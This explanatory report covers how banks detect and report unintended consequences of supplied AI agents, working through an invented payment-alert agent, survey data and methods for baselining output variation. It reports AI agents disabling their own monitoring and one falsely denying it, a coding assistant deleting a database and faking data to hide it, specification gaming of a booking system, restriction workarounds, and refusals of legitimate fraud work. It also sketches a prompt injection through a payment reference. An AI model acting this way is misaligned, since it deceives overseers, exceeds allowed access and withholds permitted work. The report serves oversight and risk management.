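# Detecting and reporting unintended consequences of an AI system's behaviour in a financial institution

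## Banks, the AI models they buy, and the teams that watch them

To detect and report the unintended consequences of an AI system's behaviour, a financial institution has to notice that the system has begun to act differently or to have effects nobody intended, work out why, and tell the company that can fix the problem. This is often another company, because banks, insurers and asset managers buy many of the AI models they use. A supplied model is one that the institution uses but that another company, the vendor, trains, serves and can change. Some supplied models answer questions from staff. Others are part of agents, which are AI systems that produce text and also take actions through tools, such as querying a database or drafting a payment.

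### What institutions use AI for

The most detailed recent figures come from Britain. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope differ from year to year, so these figures measure the rise only roughly. A smaller group of 105 firms completed the full survey, which included questions on AI agents, and 80% of them have deployed agents.

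Productivity and coding agents are the most common types, and most of the work is advice to a person. Of the 105 firms, 80% use agents for decision support, 46% have agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% have agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expect to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The typical agent in a British bank therefore does not move money, but it can read sensitive data and influence the decisions of the person who does.

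Other countries report similar levels of use. Nearly nine in ten of the significant banks in the euro area use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In Japan, more than 90% of financial institutions use it, according to a Bank of Japan survey reported in Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026). Globally, only 52% of firms are experimenting with agents, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating all such claims with caution because the industry has no clear definition to count by. Their caution is reasonable, since a bank whose programmers use a coding assistant can give the same survey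 answer as a bank whose agent sorts fraud alerts.

There is less dispute about how financial firms use AI. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, documents live deployments in fraud and financial crime, customer operations, capital markets, insurance and payments. Research from the European Central Bank (ECB) adds credit scoring and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

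Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third parties supply 39% of all AI systems in the British survey, up from 17% in 2022. They also supply 53% of the systems that firms rate as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Highly material systems make up only about 7% of the total, but firms depend more on outside suppliers for these systems, whose failure would matter most. The averages also obscure how unevenly AI systems are spread across the industry, since ten firms account for 43% of all the systems and almost half of firms report ten or fewer.

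### One deployment, layer by layer

The example here is an invented bank that uses an AI agent to screen alerts from its payment-monitoring software. The agent reads each alert, looks up the transaction, and either closes the alert or passes it to a human investigator. After an unannounced update from the vendor, the agent starts closing more of the alerts it should pass on and querying a customer database it had not used before.

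The supplied model is only one part of that agent. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* describes such AI systems as combinations of data pipelines, foundation models (large general-purpose models), prompt layers, rule-based components and external APIs (the interfaces through which one company's software calls another's). The deployment is the whole system in use. It has six layers, and different people control each one.

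| Layer | In the invented payment-alert agent | Who can change it | What the bank can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that reads an alert and produces a decision | The vendor | What goes in and what comes out |
| Serving software | Programs that run the model on the vendor's or a cloud company's computers, with their settings and filters | Whoever runs those computers; the bank sets a few options | Response times, error codes, usually a version name |
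| Instructions | Standing text that accompanies every request, such as the grounds for closing an alert | The bank's developers; a software supplier may add text of its own | Its own text in full, the supplier's often not at all |
| Retrieved documents | Procedures, past cases and payment details that software looks up and adds to the request | Anyone who can edit the source, including a customer who types a payment reference | Everything, if the bank logs what each request contained |
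| Tools | Functions that search transactions, close an alert or open a case | The bank's IT staff, or the firm that sold the connector | Each call and its result, if the bank logs them |
| Permissions | The account the agent runs under and the databases that account may read | The bank | Everything |

The bank can see all of the AI system's permissions but can inspect almost none of the model. The vendor can inspect the model but cannot see the bank's procedures, databases or access rights. Neither company can explain a fault alone if it involves both the model and the bank's setup.

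A change in one layer can also look like a change in another. For example, a change in the model shows up as a change in tool calls, because the model selects which tool to call. A bank employee's edit to a procedure document can look, from the outputs, exactly like a vendor's update. And a vendor can truthfully say that the model is the same even though its engineers have altered the software that serves it.

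In the invented case, the vendor's update cannot have given the agent access to the customer database, because only the bank can grant it. Either the agent's account had always had access without using it, or someone at the bank had just added it. The update may well have led the agent to start looking there, but it could do so only because the bank's settings allowed it. These are separate faults, the first the vendor's and the second the bank's, and a report to the vendor can help with only the first.

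### From vendor to bank

Some banks call a vendor's model directly, under their own contract. Often, though, a bank uses the model through an intermediary, which may be a cloud platform that offers models from several vendors or a software firm that has built a model into a fraud-screening or customer-service product. Both can be involved, as when a bank buys a product from a software firm that calls the vendor's model on a cloud platform.

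vendor (trains and updates the model) → intermediary (hosts it or builds it into a product) → bank (adds instructions, documents, tools and permissions)

Update notices and complaints both have to pass along this chain. The vendor tells its customer about a new version, but that customer may be the intermediary, which may not pass the notice on to the bank. When the bank finds a fault, its contract gives it a claim on the intermediary, whose support staff can examine their own software but not the model. The vendor's engineers can examine the model but may not know that the bank uses it.

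The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the cloud and compute relationships that British firms reported, according to DIGIT. The UK Treasury has designated four providers as critical third parties because the financial system depends on their services: the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight notes that financial regulators were due to start overseeing their resilience in July 2026. No specialist developer of AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list. Under the regime, each bank is still responsible for its own checks on suppliers. A global survey, summarised in the law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, found unresolved friction between financial firms and vendors over who is accountable. It also restated the regulators' standard position that the firms are liable, which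 makes a bank liable for behaviour whose source it cannot inspect.

### The teams, and what each one sees

Banks traditionally manage risk through three lines of defence. Business units own the risks they take, specialist risk functions set limits for those units and challenge them, and internal audit checks both. AI deployments span all three lines, and when one goes wrong, at least six teams hold part of the evidence.

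The business owner is the manager whose unit uses the system. At the invented bank, this is the head of payment fraud. McKinsey makes this side of the bank responsible for designing, deploying and monitoring AI uses, and for managing incidents. The business owner sees how many alerts the agent closes, how long investigators take and what they complain about. After the update, fewer alerts reach the investigators, and the business owner could easily mistake this for the efficiency that justified buying the agent.

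IT operations keeps the system running and monitors its availability, response times, error rates and cost. A wrong answer counts as a success on all of these measures if it arrives promptly and in the right format. The security operations centre, the team that monitors the bank's systems for security events and responds to them, sees logins, data accesses and network traffic. Its rules are mostly designed to detect intruders. When an agent's account reads a database it has permission to use, the activity looks like an employee doing their job, unless someone has recorded which databases the agent normally uses.

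Model risk management validates models and monitors whether they still perform as expected. It developed around credit and capital models that the bank built itself and changed on a timetable. The bank now needs to compare the payment-alert agent's current accuracy with its accuracy at approval. Model risk staff have the approval figure, but their next review may be months away. Third-party risk vets suppliers and keeps the contracts, security certificates and change notices. It sees none of the agent's outputs, and at the invented bank it has received no change notice. Internal audit examines whether the other teams' controls work, usually on samples and well after the event.

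According to McKinsey, 90% of banks have added a central AI team, which sits between the business units and the risk functions and provides common standards, tools and technical support. This team would be well placed to collect the scattered evidence, though the role McKinsey describes does not include a duty to investigate.

So every team at the invented bank can miss the fault without being careless, because each sees only part of what is happening and nothing in that part looks broken. At a closed discussion in October 2025, heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies told the consultancy Oliver Wyman that some AI systems fall only partly within their remit, which leaves it unclear who monitors and who owns them. They wanted banks to decide what each existing committee does before setting up new ones, and they complained that many vendors and AI teams come from outside banking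 and do not know its controls. Ten institutions are a small sample, but the participants would be accountable for such gaps in monitoring.

There is also a technical reason. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading signal depends on a licensed language model. When the vendor upgrades the model, the fund's pattern of returns shifts. No alert fires, because the data feed, the language model and the step that builds the portfolio each work as specified. The components fail only in combination, and each audit examines a single component. The example is plausible because there is no reason to expect a signal tuned to one version of a model to suit the next. The same applies to instructions that the invented bank's developers wrote and tested against the old version.

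### How ready institutions are

DIGIT reports that 94% of the British firms that completed the full survey have firmwide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half carry out ongoing monitoring, and similar shares test for data leakage or review systems periodically. The monitoring figure is more relevant to whether firms would notice a changed model, because a policy does not detect changes.

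Wraight reports that 24% of survey respondents have deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% rely on vendor assurance and contracts. These documents record the vendor's commitments and an assessor's earlier findings, but not how the model handled yesterday's alerts. The most common governance difficulty in the survey, cited by 54%, was applying model risk management to vendors' models.

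Few banks in continental Europe are equipped to check generative AI. According to McKinsey, fewer than 30% of European banks have brought generative AI and agents into their model risk frameworks. A quarter have a dedicated validation team for them, 18% have specific validation standards, and 4% have built dedicated tools. McKinsey sells advice on this subject and the banks reported these figures themselves, but they have little motive to understate their readiness. In the United States, supervisors' guidance on model risk leaves out generative AI.

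In an informal LinkedIn poll by Aldridge and Krawciw in May 2026, 88% of the finance professionals who responded reported no operational governance framework for agents, while none was unaware that their institution or industry used them. The respondents selected themselves, which could have biased the result in either direction. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the true gap is probably wider, because people who answer such polls pay more attention to AI than most. But people frustrated with their employer's controls may also be keener to answer, which would inflate the figure. The poll therefore suggests that the complaint is common, but it can't reliably show how common.

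Their other count is more reliable. They examined the Form ADV filings, which investment advisers submit to US regulators, of 100 of the largest American money managers. Of these, 75 disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of the 75 disclosed a formal AI governance policy. The 24 is a minimum, because a manager can have a policy without mentioning it in a filing. The gap between this result and the 94% of British firms with policies may reflect disclosure habits as much as any difference in practice.

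Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to crack down on failings in the use of AI that it has detected at more than 200 financial firms. Many banks also have older IT weaknesses. The ECB's latest review of the banks it supervises found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of them, according to Walker (2026) in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The review did not single out AI, but a bank needs the same logs and access records to find out which database an AI agent read as it does to trace an intruder.

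## What counts as an unintended consequence

An unintended consequence is an effect of the deployment's behaviour on operations or security that neither the bank nor the vendor intended. The invented bank has two possible examples. Its payment-alert agent closes alerts it should pass on, and it reads a customer database it had not used before.

Behaviour covers everything the deployment does or fails to do, including answers, tool calls and refusals. An effect is a change in the bank's work or its protection, so a surprising action that changes neither has no consequence in this sense. An effect counts as intended if the bank or the vendor wanted it or knowingly accepted it. Acceptance must count because every bank that approves an AI system knows it will make some errors, even though nobody wants them.

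The term "unintended consequence" excludes effects that someone other than the bank or the vendor caused on purpose. For example, neither of them intends a cyberattack to succeed, but it would be odd to call a successful attack an unintended consequence, because the attacker intended it.

### Six similar problems

Ordinary errors are the easiest to mistake for unintended consequences. Suppose that in the invented bank's approval tests, the agent wrongly closed 2 of every 100 alerts it should have passed on, and the head of payment fraud accepted that rate. Two misses in the next 100 such alerts would be ordinary errors, but nine would almost certainly mean that the error rate had risen. The 2% is also an average over all kinds of payment. If the rate stays at 2% but every miss now involves a payment to a newly opened account, the bank has a gap that it never accepted and that a criminal could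 find.

An AI system isn't doing anything during its own outage. Requests fail, alerts queue up and IT operations restores the service. An outage is harder to classify when an agent causes it in another system. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes a dispute over one such case. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 an engineer at Amazon Web Services let the company's AI coding assistant, Kiro, try to fix a problem by itself, and that Kiro disrupted a system for exploring costs for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the disruption came from a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and could have happened with any developer tool. Both accounts can be true because, as with the invented bank's database, the agent may have taken an action that its permissions allowed. The disruption would then be a consequence of the agent's behaviour,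 whoever set up the role.

Attacks and deliberate misuse differ from unintended consequences because somebody wanted the result. In its list of the risks of agents in banking, the consultancy Deloitte has a separate entry for attackers who feed an agent crafted inputs so that it carries out unauthorised actions. At the invented bank, a fraudster could type a payment reference worded as an order to close the alert. Misuse comes from someone with legitimate access, such as an investigator who has the agent look up a neighbour's account. In a log of tool calls, both can look the same as a query that the agent made unprompted. A bank that logs only tool calls cannot tell them apart, because the difference is in the text that the agent received beforehand.

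Sometimes the agent stays the same but the bank's customers or data change. When criminals adopt a new kind of scam, the agent may miss more fraud even though it treats familiar alerts as it did when it was approved. The bank then has to revise its instructions to the agent, and the vendor has nothing to repair. Rerunning old alerts through the agent and comparing its decisions with the earlier ones helps show whether the change is in the agent or in the bank's customers or data.

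Vendors also change their models on purpose, and a bank may dislike an effect that the vendor wanted. An effect counts as unintended if the vendor did not intend the effect itself, even though it nearly always intends the update. The vendor of the invented bank's model meant to release a new version, but it had no reason to want a model that misses fraud.

Any of the six could first appear as a rise in missed alerts or an odd log entry. At first, a bank can only suspect an unintended consequence, and it has to investigate to confirm it.

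### Effects on operations and on security

Operational effects are delays, wrong decisions, extra manual work and cost. They tend to appear in figures that somebody already watches, such as the backlog of alerts or the monthly bill.

Effects on security posture are changes in the protection of the bank's systems, data and access rights. An agent might read new data, gain wider permissions, weaken a log or copy a password to a place where others can see it. These changes may cause no immediate harm. A bank can run for months with a weakened log, then find after a break-in that it has no record of what the intruder did. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, argued in October 2026 that observability tools, the software that records what a system does, should count as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. On that view,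 a weakened log is a security effect even if nobody has exploited it yet.

One behaviour can have both kinds of effect. For example, each database query the invented agent makes adds time and cost to the handling of an alert, which is an operational effect. The software then includes the query's result in its next request to the model, which runs on computers operated by the vendor or a cloud company. Customer records that used to stay in one database now pass through another firm's systems and perhaps into its logs. The bank did not assess any of these effects before it approved the agent.

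| Behaviour | Effect on operations | Effect on security posture |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a customer database it had not used before | Slower handling of alerts, higher charges | Customer data reaches systems and logs that nobody assessed |
| Closes alerts it should pass on | Fraud losses, cases to reopen later | An account that a criminal has taken over stays in use |
| Repeats the same search thousands of times | Other systems slow down | Security staff have to find real warnings among the repeats |
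| Turns off a warning in order to finish a repair | The repair finishes sooner | Security staff stop receiving the warning |
| Refuses to analyse a fraudulent email | Investigators do the work by hand | Staff take longer to block the sender |

Deloitte describes a case like the third, in which an agent that optimises investment portfolios loops through thousands of scenarios every few seconds and slows other critical systems. The fourth is difficult because its operational effect looks like an improvement. A business owner who judges the agent by speed would have no reason to complain, and the team that could object no longer receives the warning.

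### Hard cases

An agent can do its task correctly and still leave the bank less secure. Galletti (2026) warned in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent pursuing its assigned goal may do something unexpected and open up a weakness that staff struggle to notice as it happens. The weakness can grow while the agent keeps working.

In an everyday example from Australia, a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. According to *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, the assistant found that the gym's booking software did not enforce the restrictions it displayed. CSIRO treats the case as a mild form of specification gaming, which means achieving the measurable objective while defeating the purpose of the task. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called it Australia's first known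 autonomous AI hack, set off by an innocuous request.

Whether such a route counts depends on its effects. If the invented agent starts reading the largest payments first, the route is unexpected but affects no one, so it doesn't count. If the agent copies case notes to a shared folder because a tool limits the length of its input, the route counts even if the alert gets the right decision, because more people can now read the notes. The new database queries count for the same reason, and would still count if they made the agent more accurate.

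Vendors use a different criterion. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers unintended actions, a broader category than unintended consequences because it requires no effect. It describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic reported these cases even though it judged their real-world impact minimal. The broader category suits a company that wants to learn how its model behaves, but a bank has fewer people to study behaviour for its own sake and more reason to begin with effects.

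An agent's route may also look harmless one step at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says of banks' controls that auditors are used to testing individual steps, such as a transaction approval, and must now test the full path an agent takes, including any unexpected path. A bank therefore has to judge the effect of the whole run. For example, an agent may be permitted to read a customer's address and to send an email, but no one at the bank would allow it to email customers' addresses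 to an outsider.

A vendor's safety update can also have effects that a bank cannot easily classify as intended or unintended. For example, a vendor might train its model to refuse help with scams, and the model might then refuse to explain a scam email to the bank's fraud investigators. The vendor probably meant the model to refuse only criminals, in which case the backlog of unexplained emails is an unintended consequence of an intended change. If the vendor foresaw these refusals and accepted them for the sake of safety, the effect was intended, and the bank has a product decision to contest or work around. The investigators would see the same refusal message in both cases, so they could not tell from it whether the effect was intended.

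In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on hidden limits in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model that affected some AI researchers and developers. The model still answered their requests, but Anthropic had deliberately made the answers less effective without telling the user. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After critics objected, it made the change visible. Fortune reported a day later that flagged requests would openly fall back to an older model, and that software calling the model directly would receive a reason for any refusal. The limits were unrelated to fraud work, and Anthropic had described them in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. Even so, a user who received a weakened answer could easily have taken it for a fault. A bank in that position can establish the effect, but it has to ask the vendor whether anyone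 intended it.

Customers' own agents fall outside the definition, although they can seriously affect a bank. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Axios, October) that major American banks had detected third-party agents operating inside customer accounts. Customers had usually given the agents permission and a password, which most banks' guidelines forbid. Some agents contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. Many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed the activity, and one executive had trouble telling whether an agent was authorised at all. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* also reported that banks had detected personal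 agents inside accounts.

For the bank, customers' AI agents are a matter of account access and fraud. The bank did not buy these agents or write their instructions, and it has no contract with their vendors. It sees a login and a series of clicks. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software that acts as the customer. Major US banks are warning customers that they could be financially responsible for an agent's mistakes, according to *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026).

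Customers' AI agents can still affect the bank's own deployment. If thousands of customers let software move their money overnight, the hypothetical payment-alert agent will receive alerts unlike those in its approval tests, and its error rate may rise even though the model hasn't changed. The cause would be a change in the bank's customers, so the bank would be wrong to blame the vendor's latest update.

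The last hard case concerns how an AI system interprets its instructions. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their own conduct. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards before weakening them, and one later falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) noted that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and were not among the company's most severe.

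The effect was unintended even though the agents were following an instruction, because an instruction does not authorise every action that its words could cover. A manager who tells a new clerk to stop bothering people with emails has not told the clerk to switch off the fraud warnings. Whether an effect is intended depends on what the person giving the instruction would have accepted, and nobody at OpenAI had accepted a loss of monitoring. The incidents therefore fit the definition, with OpenAI as both vendor and user. The false denial also shows that an agent's own account of what it did or why cannot settle whether an effect was intended, so a bank needs records that the agent cannot alter.

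### Should staff report every unexpected action?

Galletti's warning might suggest a simple rule, which is to report everything unexpected. The argument for it has five premises.

1. An unexpected action can create a weakness even when the task succeeds.
2. The person who notices the action often cannot tell whether it has done so.
3. The weakness can grow while the agent keeps working, so waiting is costly.
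4. Other people, in the security team or at the vendor, have evidence that the observer lacks.
5. A report costs little compared with a weakness that nobody finds.

If all five hold, staff should report every unexpected action and let others decide which ones matter. Galletti's warning supports the first three, and the OpenAI incidents illustrate at least the first. The fourth follows from the bank and the vendor knowing different things.

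The fifth premise is the weak one, because a single report takes little effort but the same people have to read all of them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them with no known real-world harm. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so odd behaviour in a small percentage of them is enough to produce that many incidents. A large bank's agents could handle as many alerts in a few weeks.

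People also read such reports badly. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business told American Banker that "people just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks" (*Another potential AI problem*). An investigator who has dismissed three hundred harmless reports will probably give the next one less attention, even if it is the one about the customer database.

An automated flag doesn't establish that a consequence was unintended. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a tool that checks whether agents are interpreting instructions properly, says a flag means only that someone needs to review the agent's actions. The tool can flag legitimate activity and can miss real problems.

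Anthropic reported that in 2026 it searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which is more than any human team could have read. Anthropic used Claude to review these and identified four serious incidents, all of which it already knew about. That is one serious incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

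These figures partly support the objection. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts only because it had kept them, and software did most of the reading. High volume is a good reason not to send every unexpected action to a person, but the bank should still record each one so that it can go back when a pattern emerges. For changes to AI agents, Dimitriadis similarly recommends a trigger based on risk, so that auditors don't treat every update equally.

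A better rule is to have software record every unexpected action and pass on to people only those that may have had an effect. The software will sometimes sort actions wrongly, so some cases will be missed. A bank can estimate how often this happens by having someone read a random sample of the actions that weren't passed on.

### A working test

To apply that rule, staff need a test that they can use on the day, with the evidence they have. The definition alone is not enough, because it depends on the intentions of a vendor that may take weeks to answer. An observation is a suspected unintended consequence when three things are true:

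1. The deployment did something, or failed to do something, that contributed to an effect.
2. The effect changed the bank's operations or its security posture, even if nobody has lost anything yet.
3. No record shows that the bank or the vendor chose the effect or accepted it in advance.

The records relevant to a suspected unintended consequence are the approval document with its error rates, the agent's instructions, the list of data it may use, the bank's own change log and the vendor's notices. The suspicion ends if the bank finds that an attack, misuse, an outage or a change in its own data explains the effect, or if the vendor confirms that it intended the effect. The seriousness of the effect is a separate judgement.

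Both of the invented bank's observations count as unintended consequences. In the first, the agent closed the alerts, fraud got through, and the misses exceeded the rate the bank had accepted. In the second, the agent read the database, customer data travelled further than before, and no document lists that database among the agent's sources. The account's permission to read the database doesn't count as acceptance unless someone granted that permission with this use in mind. The refusals to fraud investigators also count as unintended until the vendor says they were deliberate. The customers' agents don't meet the first condition, because they are not part of the bank's deployment.

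The test errs towards treating an effect as an unintended consequence, which is probably right. An attack or a change in customers also needs someone's attention, so a wrong first label only means transferring the case to another team, while a dismissed effect may go on for months. Wrong labels create the most extra work at banks with poor records. If nobody wrote down what an agent may do, the third point excludes almost nothing, and staff will suspect everything the agent does.

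### What the public record contains

Published accounts of a bank's own agent causing such an effect are hard to find. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), a trade publication for American bankers, described the dangers as "not hypothetical scenarios," but its examples came from other industries. Replit's coding assistant reportedly wiped a startup's production database during a freeze on changes and generated fake data to hide it. McDonald's ended a trial of AI ordering after repeated mistakes, and Air Canada lost a case over its liability for AI.

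In a closer case, which involved no agent, a bank employee put customer data into an AI app that the bank had not authorised. *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reports the bank's claim that it contacted the app's vendor in time to keep the data out of any model's training. The harm came from what the employee did, and the app would have had the same data however its model behaved.

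The silence has several plausible explanations. Banks may have few agents that can cause much trouble. Very few firms in the British regulators' survey let agents act largely on their own, and Alexander and Xiao doubt the industry's claims about adoption. Banks may also miss incidents, since only about half of those firms carry out ongoing monitoring. Or they may notice an incident but record it as an outage or a misconfigured permission, as Amazon did with Kiro.

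Finally, they may know about a consequence and not report it. Mills reported that many of the incidents the AI companies were investigating in September had not become public. Even a published account can omit who was affected. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations in its October cases, partly at their request. A bank has at least as much reason as those organisations to want its name withheld.

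The lack of public reports is reasonable evidence that no bank's agent has wrongly emptied thousands of accounts, because customers, courts or regulators would probably have made it public. It is much weaker evidence about smaller operational effects, which a bank can correct without telling anyone. It is almost no evidence about security effects, because an agent that reads the wrong database may leave no trace outside the bank's own logs. The AI companies' figures can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen in banks, because many of their incidents come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, with tasks and permissions that a payment-alert agent does not have.

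## Telling a real change from ordinary variation

The invented bank accepted in advance that its agent would close 2% of the alerts it should pass on. To show that the agent now does worse, the bank needs to know how much that rate varies when the system hasn't changed. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so two test results will rarely match exactly even if the vendor has changed nothing. The baseline is the recorded measurement of normal behaviour. A behaviour change is a difference from the baseline that is larger than repeated runs of an unchanged system produce.

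### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same request always gets the same answer.

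In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending a 235-billion-parameter model one request, for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, when 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

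The same prompt can produce different answers because computers round numbers as they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A busier server therefore produces very slightly different numbers, and occasionally the difference is enough to swap the two most likely tokens. The texts then diverge, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. So the bank's answer can depend on how many other customers are using the server, though not on what they ask.

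When the lab substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a separate test on a smaller model, the routines increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, an open program for running models. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can switch on such a mode, but with a supplied model it can only ask the vendor or the intermediary to do so.

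Hardware can also change a model's results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with models set to always pick the most likely token. For one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of up to 9%. This variation almost disappeared when the computers stored numbers more precisely. A vendor that moves its customers to new chips could therefore change their results without changing the model. Customers of hosted models see the combined effect of hardware and other sources of variation. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, with settings meant to remove all randomness, and accuracy still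 varied by up to 15% between runs.

The bank's own part of the deployment also adds variation. If the search software finds two equally relevant procedures, it may put either one first, which changes the request the model receives. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, attributed variation in their earlier runs to retrieval order and batching, and they wrote a search tool that breaks ties by a fixed rule. In a separate check, however, changing the order made no difference to consistency at temperature zero, so the evidence for this source is weaker than for batching. Agents amplify any variation, because changing one word in a database search can return different records, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on them.

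### What a baseline has to record

Running a set of test alerts once gives an average but doesn't show how much that average would change on a second run. A useful baseline therefore contains many runs and records their spread. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, propose a simple way to build one. They send the same request many times, each time in a fresh session, and record the share of runs that give each answer.

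One test used a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The prompt's rules rated anyone with a debt ratio between 30% and 50% a medium risk, so the right answer was medium. Across 100 runs for each combination of wording and temperature, a small Google model sometimes answered high, and how often depended strongly on the wording. Telling it to review the ratio did not help. A baseline is valid only for the exact instructions that produced it, so a bank that edits its prompt needs a new baseline.

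Garcia-Lorite and Merino compare two sets of answers using measures such as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each answer. Suppose the invented agent used to close 70% of a sample of ordinary alerts, pass on 25% and ask for more information on 5%, and now the shares are 74%, 20% and 6%. The differences are 4, 5 and 1 points, so the distance is 5 points. The bank can measure the distance from last week's answers or from the original baseline. The original baseline is safer, because a miss rate that rises by a tenth of a point each week never looks unusual beside last week's.

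Rare behaviour may not appear in the baseline, but the bank can still estimate an upper limit on its rate. If an event never occurs in *n* independent runs, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Suppose the example agent never queried the customer database in 3,000 baseline runs. The true rate was then probably below 1 in 1,000, and chance alone would almost never produce twelve such queries in the next 1,000 comparable runs.

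Tool calls need their own baseline, because they vary far more than decisions do. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 synthetic cases, half of them compliance alerts and half errors in financial data. After he excluded runs with invalid records, about 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's matched the most common decision for the same case. For the full path, meaning every tool call with its inputs and results, the figures were 52% and 45%. The lowest possible score with three runs is 33%, when all three paths differ, so neither model was far from taking a different path every time. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. But in one run it worded a search differently and found no history, while in the other two it found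 a record of 50 earlier cases.

A bank that raised an alarm at every new path would therefore get constant alarms, but it could miss a change in what its agent reads if it compared only decisions. A record coarser than the full path, such as a list of the databases each run accessed, should vary less and still show the invented agent's new query.

The number of runs also has to stay the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the arithmetic for an agent that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that all *k* runs agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. A bank that went from three runs to eight to be more careful would see its consistency score fall sharply, even though the agent had not changed.

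### Are small models more repeatable?

Banks could avoid the problem by choosing models whose output never varied, if such models existed. Khatchadourian and Franco, of IBM, concluded that small models come close. They ran five models on three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, writing short client messages with a fixed disclaimer, and turning plain English into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at temperature 0.2, for 480 runs.

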